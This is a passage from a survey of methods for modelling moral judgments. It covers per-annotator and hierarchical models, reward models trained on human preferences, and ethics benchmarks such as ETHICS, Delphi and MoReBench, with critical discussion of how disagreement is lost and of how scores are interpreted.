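Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) × Rᵢ + γᵢ × Σⱼ αᵢⱼ × Rⱼ

R is a person's welfare, γᵢ is how much i cares about others compared with herself, and αᵢⱼ is how much she values person j. That value comes from general principles:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wᵢᵖ × fᵖ(i,j)

Each f is 1 if a relation holds between the two people and 0 if it doesn't. The relations include being kin, belonging to the same group, having helped each other, and simply being a person. The w's are i's weights on these relations, and φ covers anything else she feels about j. The last equation links her to her group:

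Wᵢ ~ Normal(W_group, Σ_group)

It states that her list of weights, Wᵢ, is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution. W_group is the group's average list and Σ_group is how much its members differ. (After the draw, the program rescales the weights to be positive and add up to 1.)

Suppose a woman's weights are 0.4 on herself, 0.5 on kin and 0.1 on people in general. Her sister counts as both kin and a person, so the woman gives her sister a weight of 0.6 and a stranger 0.1. If she can give either 1 unit of welfare to her sister or 4 units to a stranger, she will help her sister, since 1 × 0.6 is more than 4 × 0.1. If the stranger would gain 7 units, she will help the stranger.

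Another woman with the same weights would favour her own sister, who is a stranger to the first woman. The two could therefore disagree about whom to help in many cases even though they share a complete moral theory. Dawid–Skene would class one of them as unreliable, but a hierarchical model can recover what they have in common, provided the data record who is related to whom.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated people in two groups. The program observed between 500 and 2,000 decisions, most of them made by two individuals and other members of their group. It quickly approximated the weights of the people it saw often but remained very uncertain about the other group. That uncertainty is appropriate given the data, but a panel recruited entirely from one philosophy department could leave a model similarly uncertain about other ethicists. The simulated people's weights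 followed the model's own assumptions, so the results don't show that real moral judges vary in this way.

### Few cases per judge

Ethicists' time is expensive, so each member of a panel of five might label only 20 or 30 cases. A separate model for each ethicist could easily memorise those labels and learn nothing general. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) raises this objection to separate models for crowd workers, because each worker usually labels too few items.

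The Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should save, collected little data from each visitor. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) fitted a preference model to each of 1.3 million visitors, using only about 14 comparisons per visitor, and then averaged the models. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits one list of 24 weights per country. It covers 137 countries, after excluding those with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose model gets fewer than half of its own training choices right. Fitting by country gives each model far more data, but it treats everyone in a country as having the same weights.

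A hierarchical model falls between these two solutions, in a compromise that statisticians call partial pooling. It pulls each judge's estimate towards the group average, and it pulls harder when she has labelled few cases. In a simplified version, each case gives a rough reading of how many points of benefit a judge thinks one point of refusal cancels. Her estimated ratio is then

(n/σ² × her average + 1/τ² × group average) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

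where n is her number of cases, σ is how much her readings vary from case to case, and τ is how much the judges' real ratios differ. Suppose the group average is 2, her own readings average 4, σ is 2 and τ is 1. After one case the estimate is 2.4, after four it is 3, and after 36 it is 3.8. One odd verdict therefore hardly moves the model, but an ethicist who keeps giving similar verdicts gets an estimate of her own.

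*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies partial pooling to the judgments of Moral Machine visitors. The model adds up weighted features of the people saved, such as being young, female or a doctor, and converts the difference between two outcomes' totals into a probability of choosing each. It also estimates how the weights correlate across visitors. If people who care a lot about infants also tend to care about pregnant women, a visitor's answer about infants gives some information about both weights.

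The partly pooled model was trained on each visitor's first eight judgments and tested on the remaining five, using samples of 4 to 128 people. It predicted those five better than a single set of weights for everyone, and better than separate models that share no information between people. The separate models didn't improve as the sample grew, because data about one person could not help them predict another's judgments. The partly pooled model did improve, so even eight judgments per person are enough for individual differences to be useful.

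This is a good reply to the objection about overfitting, but a small panel limits it. The most interesting number in the formula is τ, because a value close to zero would mean that the judges share a weight. With five judges, however, τ is very uncertain. Even if a team knew each judge's ratio exactly, the 95% confidence interval for τ would run from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed spread. Narrowing that interval would take more judges, not more labelled cases.

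The bell-shaped distribution also suits a panel with a common tendency better than a panel with factions. If three ethicists have a ratio of 2.5 and two have a ratio of 1, the average is 1.9, which none of them holds. Applying this average to (4,2) gives "treat", the minority's verdict. With few cases per person, the program pulls all five estimates towards the average and may hide the split.

### An adjustment for each coder

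Texts have no ready-made list of features, so researchers usually let a neural network find them. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) added an "Annotator Layer" to BERT, an older and fairly small language model. They used the tweets from Skorski and Landowska's study, labelled by the same 23 trained coders. For each moral concern, the model predicts whether a particular coder will see a virtue (such as care), a vice (such as harm) or neither.

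In the simpler version, BERT turns the tweet into three scores, one per label. The layer adds the coder's own three numbers to these scores, and a standard formula converts the totals into probabilities. Suppose the shared scores for care, harm and neither are 0, 0 and 1, which give probabilities of 21%, 21% and 58%. If a coder's own numbers are 0, 1.5 and −0.5, the totals are 0, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability of "harm" rises to 63%. The larger version keeps 256 features of each tweet and gives every coder a full set of weights on them.

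They scored the models by F1, which is high only if a model finds most instances of a label and rarely applies it wrongly.

| Moral concern | F1 without coder information | Gain from three numbers per coder | Gain from full weights per coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +5.2 |
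| Average | 62.6 | +4.2 | +10.2 |

Knowing who labelled a tweet would not have helped if the coders' disagreements had been random noise, so the gain of about ten points shows that much of the disagreement follows a pattern. Individual weights add 16.6 points for purity but only 5.2 for fairness, so coders seem to differ less in how they understand fairness.

A coder's labelling pattern may not reflect a moral view. When Ren and colleagues replaced the three learned numbers with a measure of how often each coder used each label, the model did about equally well. They argue that the learned numbers capture more than label frequencies because the two sets of numbers differ. But since these differences didn't improve the predictions much, most of the gain in the simpler version probably comes from some coders marking moral content more freely than others. Many pairs of coders also never labelled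 the same tweets, so part of a coder's apparent outlook may come from the topics that coder was assigned.

The layer did much worse at predicting combined labels, the single label per tweet that most users want. To predict these labels, Ren and colleagues averaged the model's predictions for all 23 coders. The simpler version roughly matched a BERT model trained directly on combined labels, but the version with full weights, which had been best at predicting individuals, did substantially worse. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the data, since the model has to predict how coders would label tweets unlike any they saw.

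The combined labels may also contribute to the problem, because most of them rest on the verdicts of only three or four coders. If 60% of all coders would see "care" in a tweet, a majority of three randomly chosen coders would see it only 65% of the time. A model that correctly predicted the majority view of all 23 coders would still miss many of these labels.

Each coder labelled more than 5,000 tweets on average, and the larger version has 771 parameters per coder for each moral concern. Thirty cases per ethicist would be far too few to fit that many parameters, but might be enough to fit three with some pooling.

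In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) used far fewer annotators. Four crowd workers had marked which values lie behind short arguments. The researchers compared a separate model for each worker, a shared model with a separate final layer for each worker, and a single model that receives the worker's identity along with the text. They then flagged an argument as contested whenever the labels predicted for the workers differed. Separate models did best of the three, but their F1 of 0.36 was below the 0.51 achieved by random guessing. Models trained directly to predict disagreement scored between 0.65 and 0.80.

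Errors accumulate when a program infers disagreement from separate predictions. If each of four models is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will give the same yes/no answer on only 66% of the items on which the four people agree. But the comparison with random guessing may be unfair. Random guesses should score higher on values that people dispute more often. They didn't here, which suggests that the team scored the guesses on data balanced between disputed and undisputed items. The team says it balanced the data only for the direct models, so the test may have been harder for the separate models.

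### Grouping judges by what they value

A program can sort judges into a few groups with similar values and model each group, which leaves more data for each model than modelling every judge separately. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, did this with 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. They assumed that the travellers cared about time, cost and comfort and agreed about which routes were faster, cheaper or more comfortable. The groups could differ only in how much weight they gave each of these three values.

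The search alternates between assigning each traveller to the group whose weights best match that traveller's choices and refitting each group's weights to its new members. Because this can get stuck on a mediocre answer, the search also has an outer loop based on evolutionary algorithms like the one used for METHAD. The loop keeps a collection of groupings, picks one, favouring better ones, and sometimes alters it by adding or removing a group and slightly changing the weights. It then runs more rounds of the two steps, adds the result to the collection, and discards the worst grouping when the collection is full.

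More groups fit the travellers better but resemble one another more. The team therefore measured representativeness, the share of a traveller's choices that the group's weights reproduce, and conciseness, the share of choices on which the two most similar groups would differ. Its score for a grouping is

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

The model reproduced 80.7% of choices with one group, 81.5% with two and 84.5% with three. Two groups had the highest score, but the team preferred three because two fit the choices hardly better than one. With three groups, the weights of any two groups differed on at least 43% of choices. About 262 travellers cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 mainly about time and 38 mainly about cost.

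Going from one group to three improves the prediction by only about a third of a choice per traveller. Some improvement would appear even if the groups reflected no real differences between travellers, because the program uses each traveller's choices to assign them to a group. If a traveller picked all nine routes by tossing a coin, one fixed set of predictions would match 4.5 of the choices on average, while the best of three unrelated sets would match about 5.8.

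Better evidence that the groups reflect real differences comes from information the program never used. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared about time but 9% of the whole sample, and people on shopping trips were about twice as common in the group that cared about cost as in the whole sample. It seems less clear that "comfort" is the right name for the largest group's value. The team defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of pairs where these pointed in different directions, the definition didn't determine which route was more comfortable, so the model could rank either one higher. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this is why the single-group model put nearly all its weight on comfort. A weight can therefore reflect preferences that have little to do with its label.

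*Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) groups individual judgments instead of people. This suits ethics in one respect, because the same ethicist may base one judgment on autonomy and another on harm. The groups come from clustering written reasons, from a psychologist's list of ten basic values, or from the annotators' age, gender, ethnicity and similar attributes. The model learns an adjustment for each group, and a penalty during training pushes its average prediction for each group towards the actual share of each label in that group.

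One of the datasets, ValuePrism, contains about 218,000 stances on 31,000 situations, with reasons. GPT-4 generated all of these, rather than ethicists or any other human panel. For the part about duties, the program sorted the reasons into three groups, roughly care, protection from harm, and dignity. A psychologist chose three because a fourth group repeated themes from the others.

A second dataset contains 990 chatbot conversations. About 60 people rated each conversation for safety, and the program grouped these raters by demographic attributes. Each score in the table is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive item above a randomly chosen negative one, so random ranking would score 0.5.

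| Training method | Stances on duties | Chatbot safety |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Random groups | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Separate output for each rater, then averaged | not tested | 0.70 |
| Value or demographic groups | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The drop with random groups shows that the benefit doesn't come just from adding parameters. But the comparison with the model of separate raters is uneven, because that model averaged its outputs over all raters and so used no information about who was judging, while the grouped model was given the rater's group.

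The test on duties reveals even more of the answer, because the program places each test judgment in a group by reading the reason given for it. Someone who cites a dying animal's right not to suffer has nearly said that she supports putting it down. Parappan and Henao suggest that in practice users could state their reasons or choose a value from a list. The model then predicts what follows from a moral outlook, and the user has to decide which outlook is right.

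They also report that grouping the safety raters by gender reduced disagreement within groups by 2%, while grouping them by five attributes together reduced it by 51%. The five attributes allow 120 combinations for about 60 raters, so many raters must be alone or almost alone in their group. A rater alone in a group has no one to disagree with, so part of the 51% reduction comes simply from the groups being so small.

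### Predicting a judge the model has never seen

To find out whether a model has captured moral structure that judges share, a team has to test it on a judge whose verdicts weren't used to fit it. Suppose ten ethicists independently label the same cases. The team fits the model to nine of them and predicts the tenth's verdicts, then repeats this for each of the other ethicists. It should also keep the test cases out of training, because otherwise the model could just repeat what the nine said about them.

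The shared model's predictions for the removed ethicist should be compared with two baselines. The first is how well the ethicists predict one another, since a model shouldn't be expected to predict an ethicist perfectly if her colleagues can't. The second is how well a model predicts her judgments when it is fitted to her own labels on other cases. If that model does much better than the shared one, she has a consistent view that the shared model doesn't capture.

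Two invented panels of ten ethicists illustrate what the test can reveal. In the first, all ten have the same weights but make mistakes in 10% of cases. In the second, nobody makes mistakes, but six ethicists have the weights (2,5) and four have (1,1). These two sets of weights give different verdicts in seven of the 25 possible cases.

| How well each predicts the removed ethicist | Same weights, with slips | Split panel, one of the six | Split panel, one of the four |
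|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to the other nine | 90% | 100% | 72% |
| An average colleague | 82% | 88% | 81% |
| Model fitted to her own labels | 90% | 100% | 100% |

(The table assumes enough cases to recover the weights.)

In the split panel, the shared model predicts 89% of verdicts on average and a colleague predicts 85%. These averages are close to the 90% and 82% in the panel that agrees, so a team that published only averages could mistake a majority faction's view for a shared one. The panels differ in the scores for individual ethicists. For a member of the minority, the shared model does worse than a colleague and 28 points worse than a model fitted to her verdicts alone.

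None of the papers described here reports running this test on real annotators. Kim and colleagues predicted later answers from the same visitors. Ren and colleagues trained and tested on different tweets, but the same 23 coders labelled both sets. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues scored their groups on the travellers who had formed them, and Parappan and Henao relied on the rater's own reason or attributes. Skorski and Landowska criticise an earlier study that ranked annotators by leaving each one out, arguing that its estimates were not robust. Even a robust ranking would supply only the human side of the comparison.

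The closest attempt with ethicists is still GenEth's panel, which had four outside members. But most of the panel's questions were training cases, and nobody fitted a separate model to each outside member for comparison.

Some of these models could be tested on coders absent from the training data with little change. A hierarchical model already predicts the group average for such a coder and estimates how far the coder is likely to depart from it. In the simpler version of the Annotator Layer, a penalty keeps the coders' average adjustment close to zero, so a new coder's three adjustments could be set to zero. Ren and colleagues could leave out each of their 23 coders in turn and measure how much accuracy they lose.

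It is hard to collect enough verdicts from ethicists. If each ethicist removed from training judges 25 test cases, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, too wide to distinguish it from a colleague's 81%. With 100 cases, the margin is about nine points. The score also depends on whom the team removes, since a coder who attended the same lectures as the others, or an ethicist from the same department, may be predictable from that shared background. To check for this, the team should remove a whole department or school of thought at once and train the model on everyone else.

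## Language models trained and tested on human moral judgments

METHAD's builders had 69 cases, while companies that build chatbots can collect hundreds of thousands of human judgments about which of two answers is better, including some on moral questions. With that many labels, a model can predict its annotators' judgments far more precisely. But more labels don't make a contested label correct, and disagreement between annotators can disappear at several steps in a chatbot's training.

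### How comparisons change a chatbot's answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further on human preferences, which they collect by asking annotators to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. A widely used public dataset from Anthropic contains about 169,000 such choices.

To make a reward model, developers usually modify a copy of a language model so that it outputs a single number, the reward, for each answer. They fit the model with the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusting the rewards to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

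In the next stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

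The number β sets the weight of the reward relative to staying close to the original model. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but the same formula links the preferences to the chatbot's behaviour.

### Where the disagreement goes

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should keep pressing her fully competent father to accept a treatment he has refused. Answer A is that she should respect his refusal, and answer B is that she should keep trying. Before preference training, the chatbot gives each answer half the time. Sixty percent of annotators prefer A, so the best-fitting reward for A is 0.41 higher than for B.

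| β | Chatbot gives A | Chatbot gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

With β = 1, the chatbot gives the two answers in the same proportions as the annotators. With β = 10, it hardly ever gives the answer that 40% of annotators prefer. The reward model is the same in every row and still represents the 60–40 split as a difference in reward. The disagreement disappears when the developers train the chatbot to strongly favor the answer with the higher reward.

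Disagreement can also disappear much earlier, when the dataset is prepared. If only one annotator sees each pair, nobody knows whether a second would have chosen differently. If several annotators see it, the developers may merge their choices. Parappan and Henao note that dataset developers often treat disagreement as noise and remove it by majority vote or averaging. After a majority vote, a 51–49 split looks unanimous, and fitting pushes the two rewards as far apart as possible.

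Parappan and Henao have also extended their model of value groups to comparisons. An answer's reward can differ between groups, and each group has a "temperature" that divides the difference between two rewards. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the probability that someone in the group prefers it is 88% with a temperature of 0.5 and 62% with a temperature of 2, so the model can represent one group as more divided than another. This keeps the disagreement in the reward model, but the woman still gets one answer, so someone has to decide which group's rewards apply to her.

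Measuring how often annotators disagree requires a dataset that records several people's separate choices on each item. The rate of disagreement also depends on what they have to decide. For the benchmark *MoReBench*, described below, two experts judged whether a chatbot's answer met a written criterion, and their kappa was 0.75. The crowd workers who marked moral concerns in news articles for Skorski and Landowska's study agreed far less. The tasks and people also differed, so the question may not explain the whole gap. But an annotator's moral outlook has much less room to affect the response to "does this answer mention the patient's competence?" than to "which answer is better?"

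### Values that no annotator supplied

Christian and colleagues found that two reward models trained on the same annotator choices often have different values, which suggests that reward models don't learn their values only from annotators. They studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma family of language models. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer.

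An earlier study compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom". The new study used word lists that psychologists had validated and 54 versions of the question. When the question asked for something good, models based on Llama ranked words about authority, fairness and individual achievement higher than models based on Gemma did. Models based on Gemma favoured words about relationships, care, loyalty and sanctity.

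To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of the gap took around 100,000 comparisons or more. Models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A pair that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, although that team's method deliberately preserves some of what the original language model learned.

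Training on the annotators' choices brought the two models closer together. The Gemma model raised its scores for words like "choice", and the Llama model raised its scores for words like "families". But the choices did not settle everything. In the first worked example, the weights (10,21) and (10,29) matched all four labels but gave opposite verdicts on a new patient. Something similar presumably happens here, because few annotators compare "Love" with "Freedom", so their choices leave the order of the two words open and pretraining determines it.

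This would be a serious obstacle for a panel of ethicists. To supply 100,000 comparisons, the 53 experts who worked on *MoReBench* would have to make about 1,900 each. But one-word answers to very general questions may be an unusually hard test, and a panel that compared only answers about refused treatment might need far fewer comparisons. Developers could find out by training two reward models on the panel's choices, one from each family, and giving both the same contested cases. If the models disagree about a case, the panel's choices have not determined the verdict.

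### ETHICS and Delphi

Before preference training became common, researchers trained language models directly on moral verdicts. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a dataset of short, labeled scenarios. They kept the items on which annotators agreed.

Testing a model only on items where annotators agree can inflate its measured accuracy. Suppose annotators agree on 60 of 100 items and split on the other 40. A model that matches the majority on 95% of the agreed items and 50% of the rest has an accuracy of 77% on all the items and 95% on the agreed ones. The higher figure doesn't measure how well the model does on disputed cases, where people are likely to want advice.

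In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a model trained on large numbers of moral judgments by crowd workers. A user could type "lying to a friend" and get a reply such as "it's wrong". Schuster and Kilov (2025) write in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that Delphi's judgments were more plausible and consistent than those of other systems of its generation.

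They also explain why someone might expect a machine to learn more from a crowd than any member of the crowd knows. Crowd workers disagree about whose face appears in a blurry photograph, but they can label clear photographs of the same people, and a program trained on those labels can then identify the people in the blurry ones. Condorcet's jury theorem supports a similar hope. If each of 101 independent voters has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Perhaps a program could likewise learn from easy moral cases and then judge the hard ones better than people do.

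Schuster and Kilov deny that this works for controversial moral questions, and the comparison with photographs suggests why. A clear picture of someone can reveal who is in a blurry one, but there is no clear version of a teenager's refusal of chemotherapy that everyone agrees on and that is still the same case. If we make her younger or the treatment more certain to work, people may agree, but we have removed what they disagreed about. The theorem also implies that majorities do worse than individuals when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 will be wrong about 98% of the time, and we can't tell from the votes whether this is the case.

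If a model is trained on a crowd's labels and tested on more labels from the same crowd, its score shows only how well it predicts that crowd. The same is true for a panel of ethicists.

### Philosophers who wrote criteria instead of verdicts

*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, tests how language models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas without needing a correct verdict for each. In 59% of the dilemmas, the model advises a person. In the others, the model itself must decide how to act, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

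The team recruited 53 experts, 64% of whom had a doctorate, and asked them to list what a good answer should include or avoid. Each list has at least 20 criteria, and the lists contain 23,018 in total. The expert who wrote the list gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to 3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed the list and could add or change criteria, and the research team then checked it.

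A made-up list for a refused treatment could have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| considers whether the patient is competent | 3 |
| considers the harm of leaving the illness untreated | 2 |
| mentions the patient's family | 1 |
| recommends hiding the drug in the patient's food | −3 |

The best possible answer meets the first three and avoids the last. An answer that does all of this except mention the harm gets 7 of the 9 points, or 78%, whether it ends by recommending treatment or by accepting the refusal.

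A language model decides which criteria each answer meets. The team applied the test to the reasoning that models produce before they answer, although for some commercial models they could see only a summary of it. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about logically weighing considerations against one another. (The article's text gives 41.5% instead of 48%, but the individual scores in its table average 48%.) Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same company. The team suspects this is because the smaller models write out more of their reasoning.

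This design improves on a single label, because two experts who would give opposite verdicts on a patient may still agree that a good answer discusses her competence. But they can also disagree about the criteria. One may give the family a weight of 1 and another may think it irrelevant. If the reviewer changes the first expert's list, the score reflects only the final version. The kappa of 0.75 measures agreement about whether an answer meets a criterion, not about which criteria belong on the list. To measure that, two experts would have to write lists for the same dilemma independently. Of the experts, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

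Chiu and colleagues tested whether the criteria favour one conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a high-quality answer arguing for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group wrote one arguing for the opposite conclusion. The answers scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

These averages could not have revealed the problem. Suppose every list gave an extra ten points to its author's preferred conclusion. Because the team assigned the conclusions at random, the first group would get this bonus in about half of the dilemmas and the second group in the rest, so the averages would still be about the same. The comparison mainly shows that the two groups wrote equally well. A better test would compare the two answers within each dilemma and check whether the conclusion the list's author prefers tends to score higher.

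A smaller companion test of 150 dilemmas deals with disagreement by fixing the moral theory for each dilemma in advance, so the experts and the models must reason only as, for example, a Kantian or a utilitarian would. Models averaged 66% for Kantian deontology and 65% for utilitarianism, but 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on what self-interested people would agree to. The test's criteria are probably less contested, because experts should find it easier to agree on what a theory implies than on which theory is right, but they don't establish which theory a chatbot should follow.

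### Are the criteria too demanding?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench* underrates language models. A model writing an open-ended answer has to select and organise its points, so it will leave out some considerations it could have named. For 100 dilemmas, they therefore had models write lists of criteria, as the philosophers had done, and measured how much of the philosophers' list each model's list covered.

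| Model | Covered by its open-ended answer | Covered by its list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of the relevant considerations, but the test is probably rather easy, since Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covers more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long list of general points such as "considers everyone affected" would cover part of the human list in almost any dilemma. Comparing each model's list with the human criteria for a different dilemma would show how large that part is.

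They also had GPT-5.4 check whether the 11,450 criteria in the public half of *MoReBench* followed the dataset's instructions, which require each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include, without tying it to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The rewrites changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

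There is a good reason to remove a criterion tied to one line of argument, since an expert's own moral view could enter the score through it. But the rewritten test barely separates the models. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, now scores 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scores 89.9. Removing whatever experts might dispute has much the same effect here as removing contested cases from a training set, because it leaves questions that nearly every model can answer. Chiu and colleagues had experts write deliberately weak answers as well as strong ones, and those could be scored again to check whether the new criteria still distinguish good reasoning from bad.

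Zhu and Lazar also write that without human answers to the dilemmas, nobody can tell whether 60% is a good score. The 30 dilemmas with opposite conclusions allow a rough comparison, because experts trying to write excellent answers of about 500 words averaged 53 and 55 out of 100 on them. Under the original criteria, all 13 models in Zhu and Lazar's study averaged more than 63. The models answered more dilemmas and may have written longer answers, so their higher scores don't show that they reason better than philosophers. But since the experts averaged well below 70, a score of 70 is poor evidence that a model reasons worse than they do.

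### Lay ratings of moral advice

Other researchers ask people to rate moral advice without giving them criteria. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. On average, they found the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

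These ratings show that people like the model's advice, which matters if they are going to follow it. They can't show that the advice is right, because a rater who calls it "morally correct" has no independent way to check it and compares it with her own opinion. If Appiah tells a reader something unwelcome that most people haven't considered, he may be right and still get a low rating. Having 900 raters makes the measure of average opinion more precise, but doesn't show that the opinion is right. This is a form of McGrath's difficulty about recognising moral experts.

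Style also affects ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university students without knowing which was which. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's higher ratings to its language. Researchers could control for style in Dillion and colleagues' comparison by having the model rewrite Appiah's advice in its own style while keeping his reasons and conclusion.

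Preference training rewards a chatbot for answers that people rate highly, so a test in which people rate its answers closely resembles its training. A chatbot that had learned what raters like could score well with similar raters whether or not it had learned anything about ethics.

The choice of measure matters even when researchers compare verdicts instead of impressions. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes work by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, who compared predictions by GPT-4o and an older model with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. Predictions can correlate perfectly with ratings and still be wrong, as when people rate three acts 2, 4 and 6 and a model predicts 1, 4 and 7. The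 models tended to err in this way, rating bad acts as worse and good acts as better than people did.

### METHAD and ChatGPT

Meier compared METHAD with ChatGPT in 2026, but his only evidence about ChatGPT was one case that another team had given it in 2023. In that case, a woman in labour refuses a caesarean section that her doctor considers necessary for her and the baby. ChatGPT discussed it using the four principles of medical ethics and did not recommend a course of action.

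Meier thinks it handled beneficence and justice well but made two serious mistakes. It repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also implied that overriding her wishes for her own sake was ethically the same as overriding them for the baby's sake. Meier points out that METHAD also had the most trouble with competent patients who refuse treatment.

The first mistake is a misreading of the case, and any ethicist would correct it. The second is less clear-cut. Meier believes that overriding the mother may be justified to protect the baby, but not to protect her from her own choice. But an ethicist who thinks a competent woman's refusal is decisive in both situations would also treat them alike. ChatGPT's answer may well not have reflected such a view, but the example shows that a grader's position on a contested question can affect what counts as a chatbot's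 error.

Several generations of chatbots have appeared since 2023, and Meier warns against assuming that later models share an earlier one's faults. He considers a numerical comparison difficult because METHAD takes up to twenty values and returns a number, while a chatbot reads and writes prose. Researchers could probably get around this by giving a current chatbot the written case and asking it for a number from 0 to 1. They could then compare both systems with the verdicts of several clinical ethicists who had read the same text.

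METHAD's 69 cases are unsuitable for testing chatbots because they come from published collections that often print a preferred solution. Those solutions may have been in a chatbot's pretraining data, which would make its score meaningless. Unpublished cases from hospital committees would be safer, provided the patients' details stay private.

Meier also compares how the two systems' advice can be explained. A chatbot can generate reasons, but these don't necessarily reflect how it produced its answer. METHAD generates no reasons, but people can inspect its weights. However, the disagreement between its ten trained versions showed that an individual weight may be an accident of the search, so neither kind of explanation should be taken at face value.

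### Does an ethics benchmark need a ground truth?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark compares a model's outputs with correct answers. In ethics, this presupposes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. But emotivists hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that all such claims are false. A benchmark's builders can't assume that both are wrong.

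Without moral facts, the labels record only what some group of people said. LaCroix and Luccioni criticise attempts to use the Moral Machine data as a standard for this reason, since the fact that visitors want a car to spare the young doesn't show that it ought to. They also think dilemmas are unsuitable because philosophers design them to have no right answer. This second objection goes too far, because most respondents to the PhilPapers Survey chose one of the trolley problem's two answers, even though philosophers use the problem to test theories.

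They add that a benchmark would fail even if moral facts existed, because no dataset can cover the world's endless rare situations. That limitation is real, but driving tests and medical exams share it. Passing one doesn't guarantee good conduct in every situation, yet we are right to stop people who fail from driving or practicing medicine.

The best reply to their main argument is that a benchmark can be useful without measuring moral truth. A hospital may want to know how often a chatbot's advice differs from what experienced ethicists conclude after checking the facts and hearing the objections. If the chatbot disagrees with all of them about a competent patient's refusal of treatment, the hospital has a strong reason not to use it, whichever theory of moral facts is correct.

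LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that programs can learn to recognise unicorns although unicorns don't exist. They answer that this works because people agree about what counts as a unicorn and because the pictures are real. Moral data would at best describe preferences or conventions, which are a substitute for what the benchmark's builders claim to measure.

That is a good objection to calling a high-scoring model "ethical", especially in a company's advertising, but it doesn't apply to a benchmark that names its panel and claims only to measure agreement with it. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that conventions could be benchmarked, and they recommend talking about values instead of ethics because researchers then have to state whose values they mean. Researchers could handle contested cases honestly by having the model predict how the panel splits. If six of ten ethicists would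 treat a patient, a model that predicts 60% would score higher than one that confidently predicts either verdict.

### Verdicts, reasons or principles

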